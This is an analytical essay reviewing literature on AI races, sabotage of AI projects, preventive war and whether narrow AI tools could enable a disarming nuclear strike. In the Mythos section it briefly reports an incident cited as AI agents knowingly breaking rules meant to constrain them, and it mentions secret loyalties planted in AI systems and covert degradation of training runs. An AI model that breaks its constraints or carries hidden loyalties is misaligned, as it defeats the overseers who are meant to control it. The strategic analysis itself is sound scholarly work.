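Catching up may also be easier than moving ahead. Miles Brundage and Grace Werner, also cited in *Against racing to AGI*, point to diminishing returns from more computing power and data. A follower can also train its own model on the answers of a leader's model, a technique called distillation, or steal the leader's model. AI companies generally reach the second or third of five security levels, the highest of which means that a company can resist the most determined efforts of a powerful state.

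The usual reply is that automated research could turn a small lead into a large one. *Against racing to AGI* accepts that this is possible if better algorithms keep making it easier to find better algorithms. It depends on whether the returns to automated research shrink faster than the number of automated researchers grows, which neither side can yet establish. Theft would limit the leader's gain in either case.

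The paper uses a simple game to show why this matters for policy. Two states each decide whether to race. According to people who favour racing, each state gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a state that races alone gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. The paper lowers the value of mutual racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and the value of racing alone to 3 because the winner may not gain a decisive strategic advantage. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

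On these numbers, however, racing is never worse than holding back. The two tie if the rival holds back, and racing wins by 1 to 0 if the rival races. The case against racing therefore depends on the paper's further claim that racing makes the rival more likely to race. If it makes the rival certain to race, racing yields 1. Holding back yields 3 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it doesn't, so it is the better choice if the rival's chance of holding back is above one in three. According to the paper, the numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, and losing the race might be less bad than human extinction, which would strengthen the case for holding back.

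### Sabotage

Rivals can also attack a leader's project before it succeeds. Aschenbrenner expected a limited period in which states would have a strong incentive to disable each other's computing clusters, before somebody pulled irreversibly ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues base their strategy on this incentive. They argue that a bid for a strategic monopoly threatens other states because the leading state could dominate them if it keeps control of its superintelligence, and would endanger everyone if it loses control. They therefore expect rivals to disable any such project, and call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction.

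A rival could start by spying on the developers. It could then blackmail or place insiders to tamper with training data, or degrade a training run so subtly that the AI just performs worse than expected. If that failed, it could openly attack the cooling or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so covert sabotage might be hard to detect.

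Hiding the project would be difficult. Satellites can see large data centres, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and insiders would still be a threat. Soviet spies got into even the Manhattan Project, which had a better chance of staying out of its enemies' reach.

If this is right, a decisive strategic advantage is harder to get than Bostrom's definition suggests, because the leader must survive the period when rivals can see what it is doing and still stop it. The argument is fairly strong for projects that need enormous data centres. *Against racing to AGI* points out that progress in algorithms and chips does not depend on any particular building, so sabotage would probably only delay the advantage. It also notes that cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage, even in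 wars between countries that are good at them. AI developers with thousands of AIs fixing their software might become much harder to hack, which would leave missiles as the only threat.

This kind of deterrence also works only if a government that could build superintelligence believes its rivals fear superintelligence enough to attack. The government might also hide its work, and a rival might then bomb the wrong data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues propose clear warnings about which actions will bring which response, data centres far from cities, and inspections, perhaps by AIs that report only whether a site is following the rules. They compare these measures to the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences so that each would stay vulnerable to the other. They do not expect the standoff to last for decades.

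Foreign sabotage would do little to stop a coup. A company leader planting secret loyalties in AI systems would be using a data centre that looked like any other. A foreign government also might not mind a rival's internal troubles until it was too late to intervene.

### Preventive war

The last steps of sabotage are acts of war. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It did not attack, just as it had not attacked the Soviet Union earlier. Rendall and colleagues think states have sometimes gone to war to prevent a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, and ask whether they would do so over AI.

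They give good reasons to doubt it. Superintelligence has not been built, and leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. Nobody knows whether an attack would end a rival's programme. The two leading countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either starting a war over an activity that looks harmless. According to Patell and Guest, estimates of the danger range from those of Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end to those of Zachary Burdette, a RAND researcher, and his colleagues at the low end.

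However, the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AIs were visibly improving themselves very quickly. Rendall and colleagues add that Taiwan, which China claims, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. A crisis there could become a war over AI without anyone planning it.

Governments might also misjudge who is ahead. They can count aircraft and missiles, but they have no reliable way to measure AI capability, and a secret cyberattack might have weakened one side without its knowledge. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win. In the late 1940s the American government was wrong by at least three years about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb, and the strength of an AI programme is probably harder to estimate.

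Fear can also change how much risk a government will accept. Bostrom thought that people's dislike of all-or-nothing bets would restrain human organisations. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that this restraint might fail in a race, because officials who thought defeat intolerable might accept a chance above 10% of losing control of their AI. By contrast, Arthur Compton, a leader of the Manhattan Project, set the acceptable risk of the first atomic bomb igniting the atmosphere at about three in a million. Bostrom's view is compatible with that of Hendrycks and colleagues, because most people refuse a gamble that offers to double what they have, but many will gamble when they think the alternative is losing everything.

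Fearon doubts that even superintelligence could defeat the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces, and asks how anyone can constructively define something that, by hypothesis, people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They say viruses were hard to imagine before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real danger. This is a fair reason to keep an open mind, but it doesn't support any particular probability. Even if Fearon is right, a war could still start, because a state that wrongly feared a first strike might fire early in a crisis.

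Rendall and colleagues are especially critical of Aschenbrenner's plan. The plan seems to assume that China would not attack while the United States was building superintelligence, and that Washington could afterwards intimidate Beijing into an agreement or disarm it without unacceptable harm. It also assumes that an American government would care about safety once it had won, and that the monopoly would not help a dictator at home. Each assumption could be true, but the plan depends on all four, and an alliance with a two-year lead would have little control over whether China attacked.

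They also doubt that China is racing. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that this claim comes almost entirely from people and organisations associated with the United States. They also note that Washington has allowed sales of some advanced Nvidia chips to China, which would be odd if the two countries were racing. This is not proof, because a government can conceal its aims. But if they are right, American talk of a decisive advantage could help to create a race.

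### Promising not to use it

Patell and Guest look for a way to reduce the fear without giving up the lead. They call it "trampling" when a dominant state uses its power to threaten another country's survival, and they ask how the United States could convincingly promise not to do this. Researchers at RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies have published shorter pieces on the same idea.

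A public promise is the obvious starting point, because a government that breaks one damages its reputation. But that damage must outweigh what the government would gain by breaking the promise. Suppose an aggressive government values dominating its rivals at 100 and puts the damage from a broken promise at 20. It would make the promise and break it once it was strong enough, so its rivals would learn nothing from the promise. Normal diplomatic penalties are probably far too small to deter a government that could dominate the world. American voters might not punish a president for deceiving a foreign adversary, and other countries might no longer be able to retaliate.

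Intentions can also change. One president's promise doesn't bind the next, and the prospect of dominance might tempt people who had honestly meant to refuse it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider steps that would make trampling very difficult or impossible, so that nobody would have to trust the government's character. If such a step worked completely, the United States would arguably no longer have a decisive strategic advantage, because it would be unable to trample others and not just unwilling.

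They are more hopeful about realistic conditions, in which rivals are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use it against them. Modest reassurance might then be enough to prevent a war. They add that rivals might expect an American decisive advantage to be temporary, and so need reassurance only until they catch up. A temporary advantage would not be decisive by their own definition, which requires that the holder be able to sustain it indefinitely. Their practical point still holds if "decisive" here means strong enough to destroy a rival now. Learning that an enemy's supremacy would end in ten years will not calm a country that fears destruction next year.

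Reassurance to rivals also has to cover the companies. The American government has agreed to buy AI for military use from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and might become more closely involved with them. Rivals may not distinguish the companies from the government anyway. After Google's DeepMind built a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Rivals would put little trust in Washington's promises if they thought a company could break them, or in a company's promises if they thought Washington could take its AI.

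## 2025 to 2026: people with narrow superhuman tools, tested against the definition

Almost everyone who wrote about governments and AI after 2024 assumed that the winner of a race would have a general AI. Govind Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, starts from particular technologies instead. His *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* names seven routes to the advantage, including drone swarms, cyberweapons, social engineering and a strike that disarms a nuclear rival. He expects the winning technology to be one that people can already describe, as H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in 1914, about thirty years before anyone built one. An advanced AI would probably reach known designs before unknown ones, and whoever controlled it would use the first that worked if they feared their competitors.

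Pimpale's test is whether an actor could unilaterally halt its rivals' technological progress while continuing its own, and would plausibly have the political will to do so. This is looser than Bostrom's definition because the actor need not govern anybody, but stricter because power it would never use doesn't count. Pimpale defends leaving out governance by arguing that when AI improves gradually, an actor that freezes its rivals' progress and keeps advancing will end up dominating them anyway.

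The leaders of a treaty bloc that ran a joint AI laboratory could pass this test together, perhaps without open violence. "Unilateral" applies to the group, so if two members each owned half of what they needed, neither would pass alone.

A nuclear-armed rival is the hardest opponent for such a group because it can answer an attack by destroying cities. Pimpale argues that an advantage can be decisive only if it removes something that retaliation depends on. Retaliation requires leaders who are able and willing to order it, enough surviving weapons to carry it out, and damage that matters to the attacker. A tool that finds weapons would reduce the number that survive, and a tool that shoots down missiles would reduce the damage, even though neither tool has to make plans.

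### An alliance with two tools

Suppose an alliance has both tools and faces a rival with 200 warheads. The finder lets the alliance destroy 95% of them before launch, and the interceptors stop 90% of the rest. Each warhead then has a 5% chance of surviving and, if it survives, a 10% chance of getting through, or 0.5% overall. The chance that all 200 fail is 0.995^200, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one arrives is about 63%. If both tools reach 99%, that chance falls to about 2%.

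| Destroyed before launch | Survivors intercepted | Warheads that arrive, on average | Chance that at least one arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | None | 10 | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 55% | 4.5 | 99% |
| 95% | 90% | 1 | 63% |
| 99% | 90% | 0.2 | 18% |
| 99% | 99% | 0.02 | 2% |

Current missile defences fall well short of what the alliance would need. Pimpale's *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* reports that the United States has only 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55% chance of success. Three interceptors fired at the same warhead would stop it about 91% of the time if their failures were unrelated, so 44 could engage about 14 warheads with three interceptors each. That would be enough for the ten that survive on average in the example, but not for the twenty that would survive if the first strike destroyed 90% instead of 95%. It would also leave almost no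 interceptors for decoys.

How much risk is acceptable depends on the holder. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*, a summary of a 2025 interview, the two researchers argue that a first strike that was 95% effective would change little, because the remaining 5% of a Russian or Chinese arsenal could still do enormous damage. They also argue that most leaders would not gamble without complete certainty. That standard seems too high, since governments have run real risks of nuclear war before. Pimpale thinks that authoritarian governments, and countries already at war, might accept the loss of a city or two. But a 63% chance of losing at least one city would probably rule out an unprovoked attack by an alliance of democracies. On Pimpale's test, the alliance would lack the advantage however capable its tools were.

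### Errors that happen together

The calculation assumes that each warhead's fate is independent of the others', which is unlikely. Ten warheads on one submarine survive or sink together, and software that mistakes one decoy for a missile will probably make the same mistake with similar decoys.

If a tool's errors are correlated across warheads, a perfect result can become more likely and a failure much worse. Suppose both tools are 99% effective, but each stops either every warhead or none. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both fail one time in 10,000, and all 200 warheads arrive. The average number of arrivals is still 0.02, but a 2% chance of losing perhaps one city becomes a 0.01% chance of losing the country.

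Errors that the tools share are more serious. If both depend on the same satellites, and one fault disables both 1% of the time, there is a 1% chance that all 200 warheads arrive. An average of two would then arrive, a hundred times as many as before. A coalition might have some advantage over a single AI that designed everything, because separate teams are less likely to build the same flaw into both tools. They would lose that advantage if they connected the tools to one shared network.

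The percentages are also only estimates. Suppose the allies think it 90% likely that both tools work 99% of the time, and 10% likely that the true figures are 95% and 90%. Their overall chance of at least one arrival is then about 8%, four times what the optimistic figures imply, and most of that risk comes from the possibility that they have overestimated their tools.

Testing could reduce that doubt in most engineering, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike on the actual target, as Luisa Rodriguez notes in her account of the same interview. Fearon expands on this in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). An operator of an air traffic system learns from millions of flights, but a first strike happens once, against an opponent trying to spoil it. Simulations rest on assumptions that might be wrong, and even a very capable AI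 could not easily show that its forecast was better than anyone else's. Fearon adds that thousands of steps would have to go right. For illustration, if 1,000 independent steps each worked 99.99% of the time, all of them would work about 90% of the time.

### Finding submarines and mobile missiles

Submarines would be the hardest to find. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) describes radar satellites that can, in some conditions, see the wake a moving submarine leaves on the surface. Satellites that measure depth with pulses of light could also detect a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, but only in clear weather. Either method would locate a submarine only temporarily. To track it continuously, the alliance would need underwater drones, which still have limited ability to operate alone.

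Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, sets out the case for such tracking and gives reasons to doubt it. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect passing submarines, and software could decide where to search next. But the drones would have to be quiet and stay at sea for long periods despite their small size and limited power. Communication under water is also difficult. Watching even British and Chinese submarines, which have to use known passages, would take so many sensors that the navy would need better batteries and smaller electronics as well as better AI.

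This suggests that superhuman skill at recognising submarines would not be enough, because the shortage is partly of hardware. Having few submarines also makes any failure more serious. If a rival has four at sea and the alliance has a 95% chance of tracking and destroying each one, it destroys all four about 81% of the time. Otherwise, at least one survives with all its missiles. Fearon reports a suggestion that countries worried about transparent oceans could move their submarines to large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, out of reach of other navies.

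Mobile missile launchers are easier to find but hard to hit. Drones could watch the roads, and software could combine reports from many sensors almost immediately. Horowitz replies that knowing where a launcher was is not enough, because the information has to reach a weapon and the weapon has to arrive before the launcher moves away. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour covers almost seven kilometres in ten minutes. The attacker would also have to find and hit every launcher in a large country at the same time, while the defenders tried to hide them.

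Pimpale expects more accurate missiles to allow much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths from millions to tens of thousands and make leaders more willing to strike. These warheads would work against silos, which don't move, but they are of little use against a launcher that may be several kilometres from its last known position unless the missile can correct its course on the way.

He also points out that in peacetime Russia and China keep their mobile launchers in garrisons, most of their submarines in port and their bombers on the ground. An attacker would then only need to find a few submarines and hit known targets before anyone could respond. This is the best argument that two tools might be enough, but it requires a surprise attack, and a rival that suspected one could keep more of its forces on the move.

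Fearon cites Edward Geist of RAND, who argues that combining data from many kinds of sensors well enough for a disarming strike may be too hard for any computer, especially when the defender adds decoys. This may be too strong, because results about hard computing problems usually rule out only guaranteed solutions, and an attacker might settle for a good approximation. But the defender can choose decoys that make approximations fail.

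Attacking the people who give the orders might avoid the need to find every weapon. Winter-Levy and Lalwani say that bunkers 700 metres underground are safe from AI-targeted strikes, but that the digital networks between leaders and weapons are vulnerable. Even a successful cyberattack might not prevent retaliation, because some countries have systems designed to retaliate without those networks. Horowitz describes the Soviet system Perimeter, which would give local commanders authority to launch if it detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff. Accounts differ on whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

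AI could also help the defender. Rendall and colleagues note James Johnson's view that AI might make nuclear weapons more survivable in some respects. Horowitz suggests that pilotless aircraft or submarines that stayed out for months could make small arsenals more survivable, though most governments would hesitate to put nuclear weapons on them.

### The price of interceptors

The cost argument is the hardest part of Pimpale's case to evaluate. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country that relies on missile defence will bankrupt itself. He expects AI to do most of the design and paperwork for weapons by the mid-2030s, which could cut the cost of military hardware to about a tenth. If an interceptor cost $100,000, defending would cost less than attacking. He thinks a superpower could then afford thousands of interceptors on the ground and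 about 100,000 in space.

Pimpale's evidence comes from the accounts of two companies that launch satellites, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development took 28% to 48% of their spending, administration and sales took 21% or 22%, and producing and launching rockets took the remaining 31% to 51%. If AI did all the research and administration for nothing, total costs would fall by between half and about two-thirds. For costs to fall to a tenth of what they were, production would also have to become much cheaper. Pimpale thinks it would, and gives the example of star trackers, which satellites use to work out which way they are facing. They can cost over $100,000, although their parts may cost only a few thousand. This example shows that some components are overpriced, but not that most are.

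Decoys could reverse the cost advantage again. At 55% reliability, the alliance needs three interceptors per missile to stop about nine in ten, which would cost $300,000 at Pimpale's lower price. If each missile carried ten cheap decoys that the interceptors could not tell apart from the warhead, the alliance would need 33 interceptors, costing $3.3 million, over three times as much as the missile.

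The rival could also stop relying on missiles that follow a predictable path. Fearon lists weapons that change course at random, underwater drones that strike ports, and bombs that agents smuggle into the attacker's cities in advance. He asks why a government couldn't get small nuclear devices across a well-guarded border if drug traffickers can get large shipments across one. He thinks only an AI with something close to universal mind control could guarantee that all of these methods would fail. Russia has already responded to American missile defences by developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range.

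Smuggled bombs are the clearest problem for people with narrow tools. The finder searches for submarines and launchers, and the interceptors target missiles, so neither would help against a bomb in a warehouse. The alliance would have to rely on ordinary police and customs officers, or build a third tool. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* rightly requires a leader to overcome the most potent deterrents its rivals could build, rather than the ones they have.

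Pimpale replies that an attacker with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next. If he is right, the advantage comes from a fairly general ability to keep producing new tools. In his scenario the AIs, which need not be superintelligent, write software, design circuits and manage projects. People run the experiments and do whatever the AIs do badly, and no machine sets the goals. So his scenario requires broadly capable AI but not a unified agent. Two finished tools without the workforce that made them would probably be decisive only until the rival changed its methods.

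Pimpale estimates that the United States is about seven months ahead of China in AI, and that the leader would need two to five years to build the necessary systems. A follower seven months behind would have equivalent AI long before the leader finished. Pimpale thinks the gap may widen, because governments will guard secrets more closely and stronger AI will speed up its own development, but his plan needs a lead several times as long as the present one.

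Fearon concludes that AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence in a disarming strike against well-prepared nuclear forces. This seems to be the better-supported view for large arsenals, although he writes about a general superintelligence and admits that nobody can say much about its limits. If such a strike would be difficult with a superintelligence, it should be harder still with two narrow tools. It could be more feasible against a small arsenal with few submarines, or against a country that had not taken precautions.

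### Claude Mythos Preview

The nearest real case so far of people with a superhuman tool that others lacked involves software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview. According to Frederick Kempe, president of the Atlantic Council, the model could reportedly find and exploit thousands of previously unknown flaws in systems that banks, communications and infrastructure depend on. He says central bankers and other financial leaders in Washington that month raised Mythos in private as often as slow growth, energy prices and debt. Kempe was passing on reports and conversations, so his account is better evidence of officials' alarm than of what the model could do.

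Mythos was a general model with one outstanding skill, not a narrow tool like a chess engine. The METR tests that gave it a time horizon of at least 16 hours covered much more than hacking. People still decided who could use it and for what, and in that respect Anthropic held it much as a government holds a weapon.

By Pimpale's test, Anthropic was far from a decisive advantage. It could break into many systems, but that doesn't mean it could stop other companies from building AI, and a senior American official told Kempe that OpenAI and Google were not far behind. The hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face also suggests that Anthropic's lead in hacking was short, although one incident doesn't measure how the two companies' systems compare. Rendall and colleagues cite the incident as a case of AIs knowingly breaking rules meant to constrain them, which is a risk with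 general models but unlikely with narrow tools.

Software flaws also become less useful to attackers over time. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, which work as threats even when everyone knows about them, from covert ones, which rivals can neutralise once they learn of them. An undiscovered flaw is covert, because the software's owner can repair it after the first attack or a warning. The same model that finds flaws for an attacker can find them for the software's maintainers. Restricting access to the model delays attackers who want to use it, but gives maintainers time only if they have access too.

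Pimpale thinks attackers are unlikely to take over early-warning systems outright, but that a model like Mythos could help them confuse or delay the people who depend on those systems. That would support a nuclear strike but not replace it. Fearon points out that the effects of a cyberattack on command networks would be temporary, so the attacker would need to follow it quickly with bombing or the overthrow of the government. Countries can also disconnect their nuclear systems from outside networks more rigorously than they do now. Fearon adds that widespread hacking makes all complicated operations less certain, because commanders can't tell whether an enemy is already inside their own systems. An alliance that relied on two sophisticated tools would have particular reason to worry.

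### What people would have to supply

Even if the alliance had a finder and interceptors that were both 99% effective, people would still have to choose when to act, combine the tools, keep the preparations secret, control the defeated rival and prevent anyone from recovering.

Choosing when to attack is mostly a matter of judgement, and leaders could take months over it. The tools would work best when relations are calm, because the rival's forces are most vulnerable then, but that is also when voters and allied governments would see least reason for a nuclear attack. In a crisis the allies might be willing, but the rival would already have sent out its submarines and launchers. A single ruler would find this conflict easier to resolve than a coalition would.

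The final order also has to be quick. If the finder has located every submarine at 2:10 and may lose one by 2:30, the governments don't have time to discuss the order. They would have to delegate the decision to one commander in advance, as the three allies who disagreed about a strike could have done, and accept the risks of doing so.

Speed matters even more in combining the tools. Pimpale notes that missiles fired from submarines near the coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes. In that time, the right weapons have to receive data from the finder, and the interceptors have to receive data on which targets survived. Machines would have to do this, but it wouldn't require a general agent, since automatic missile defences already do this kind of work by fixed rules. People could write the rules in advance and test parts of them.

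The rules would fail if the rival did something that nobody had foreseen. A committee might need hours to respond, and by then the exchange would be over. Machine planning would help most here, because it could improvise at the speed of the attack. But even a machine would know only what its sensors reported. Fearon gives the example of a general who chooses between plans by tossing a coin in private. Nobody, however intelligent, can predict the choice before the order goes out.

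Coordination within the alliance would add further delay. IAPS treats the United States as a unified decision-maker in its analysis of deterrence and acknowledges that this is a simplification. The simplification is reasonable for one country with one commander-in-chief, but it would leave out most of what could go wrong in an alliance where one member owns the finder and another owns the interceptors.

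Human planning is probably weakest at secrecy. Building thousands of interceptors, a large satellite network and underwater drones would take years and involve many companies and, in an alliance, several governments. Each additional person is someone a rival can bribe, persuade or record. The finder could stay secret longer than the interceptors, because a rival may see a satellite without knowing how well its software works. But the allies would also have to keep that secret from their own parliaments, when they most needed public consent.

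They could instead make everything public. Pimpale suggests that a rival that saw it could not retaliate might give in without a fight, which would save lives and make spies less important. But the rival would have years to prepare countermeasures, and it is generally easier to keep some ability to retaliate than to eliminate a rival's. The alliance's threats would also be less believable if it might lose a city by carrying them out. Fearon compares confrontations between nuclear powers to auctions, in which the side that cares more can bid higher by running a greater risk of nuclear war. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea, but it has not been able to make North Korea give up its weapons.

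Open preparations might also make the rival more dangerous. Horowitz argues that countries are less likely to use AI recklessly in their nuclear forces when they are confident those forces would survive an attack. A government that lost this confidence might plan to launch at the first warning, or hand more of the launch decision to machines. It might then start a war by mistake before the alliance had decided anything.

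After a successful strike, the alliance would still face a country with a government, an army and many angry people. Pimpale's test doesn't require occupation. He expects a disarmed state to surrender because only the attacker would still have nuclear weapons. That seems plausible for an immediate ceasefire but less so for years of obedience, particularly if the alliance's own citizens would not support using nuclear weapons again to punish small violations. The tools would contribute almost nothing to maintaining that obedience, for which the allies would need troops, administrators and cooperative local officials.

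Human planners have long experience of this work, and it rarely depends on speed, but it is still hard. After the Gulf War, United Nations inspectors spent more than seven years looking for and destroying Iraq's banned weapons, while the Iraqi government repeatedly obstructed them. Russia or China would be a far larger task. A general AI that could run an administration or police a city with robots might make it manageable with few people, but a group with only the two tools would need very many.

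Preventing recovery would take longest. The alliance would have to find hidden warheads, stop the rival from rebuilding its submarines, and watch countries that had taken no part in the war, some of which have nuclear weapons. If the target were a NATO member, Britain and France would have treaty commitments to it, so an attacker might have to disarm several countries at once.

Under Pimpale's test, the alliance would also have to keep other countries from developing stronger AI. In the Perry World House volume, Miles Brundage describes how inspectors might check compliance with an agreement on advanced AI, and a victor could use the same methods. Few companies make the most advanced chips, and large data centres are hard to hide, so people could track most of the world's computing power without superhuman help. Finding out what the computers are doing is harder, because a data centre that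 trains weapons software looks much like one that serves online shoppers. Brundage thinks special hardware and detailed records of computer use might make this easier, but that nobody could check the very large number of smaller systems.

Slow human institutions could in principle do this, because none of it would have to happen in minutes. But they would have to keep doing it for decades, through elections and changes of leadership in every member state. Each member would also be tempted to build stronger AI itself while the others enforced the ban.
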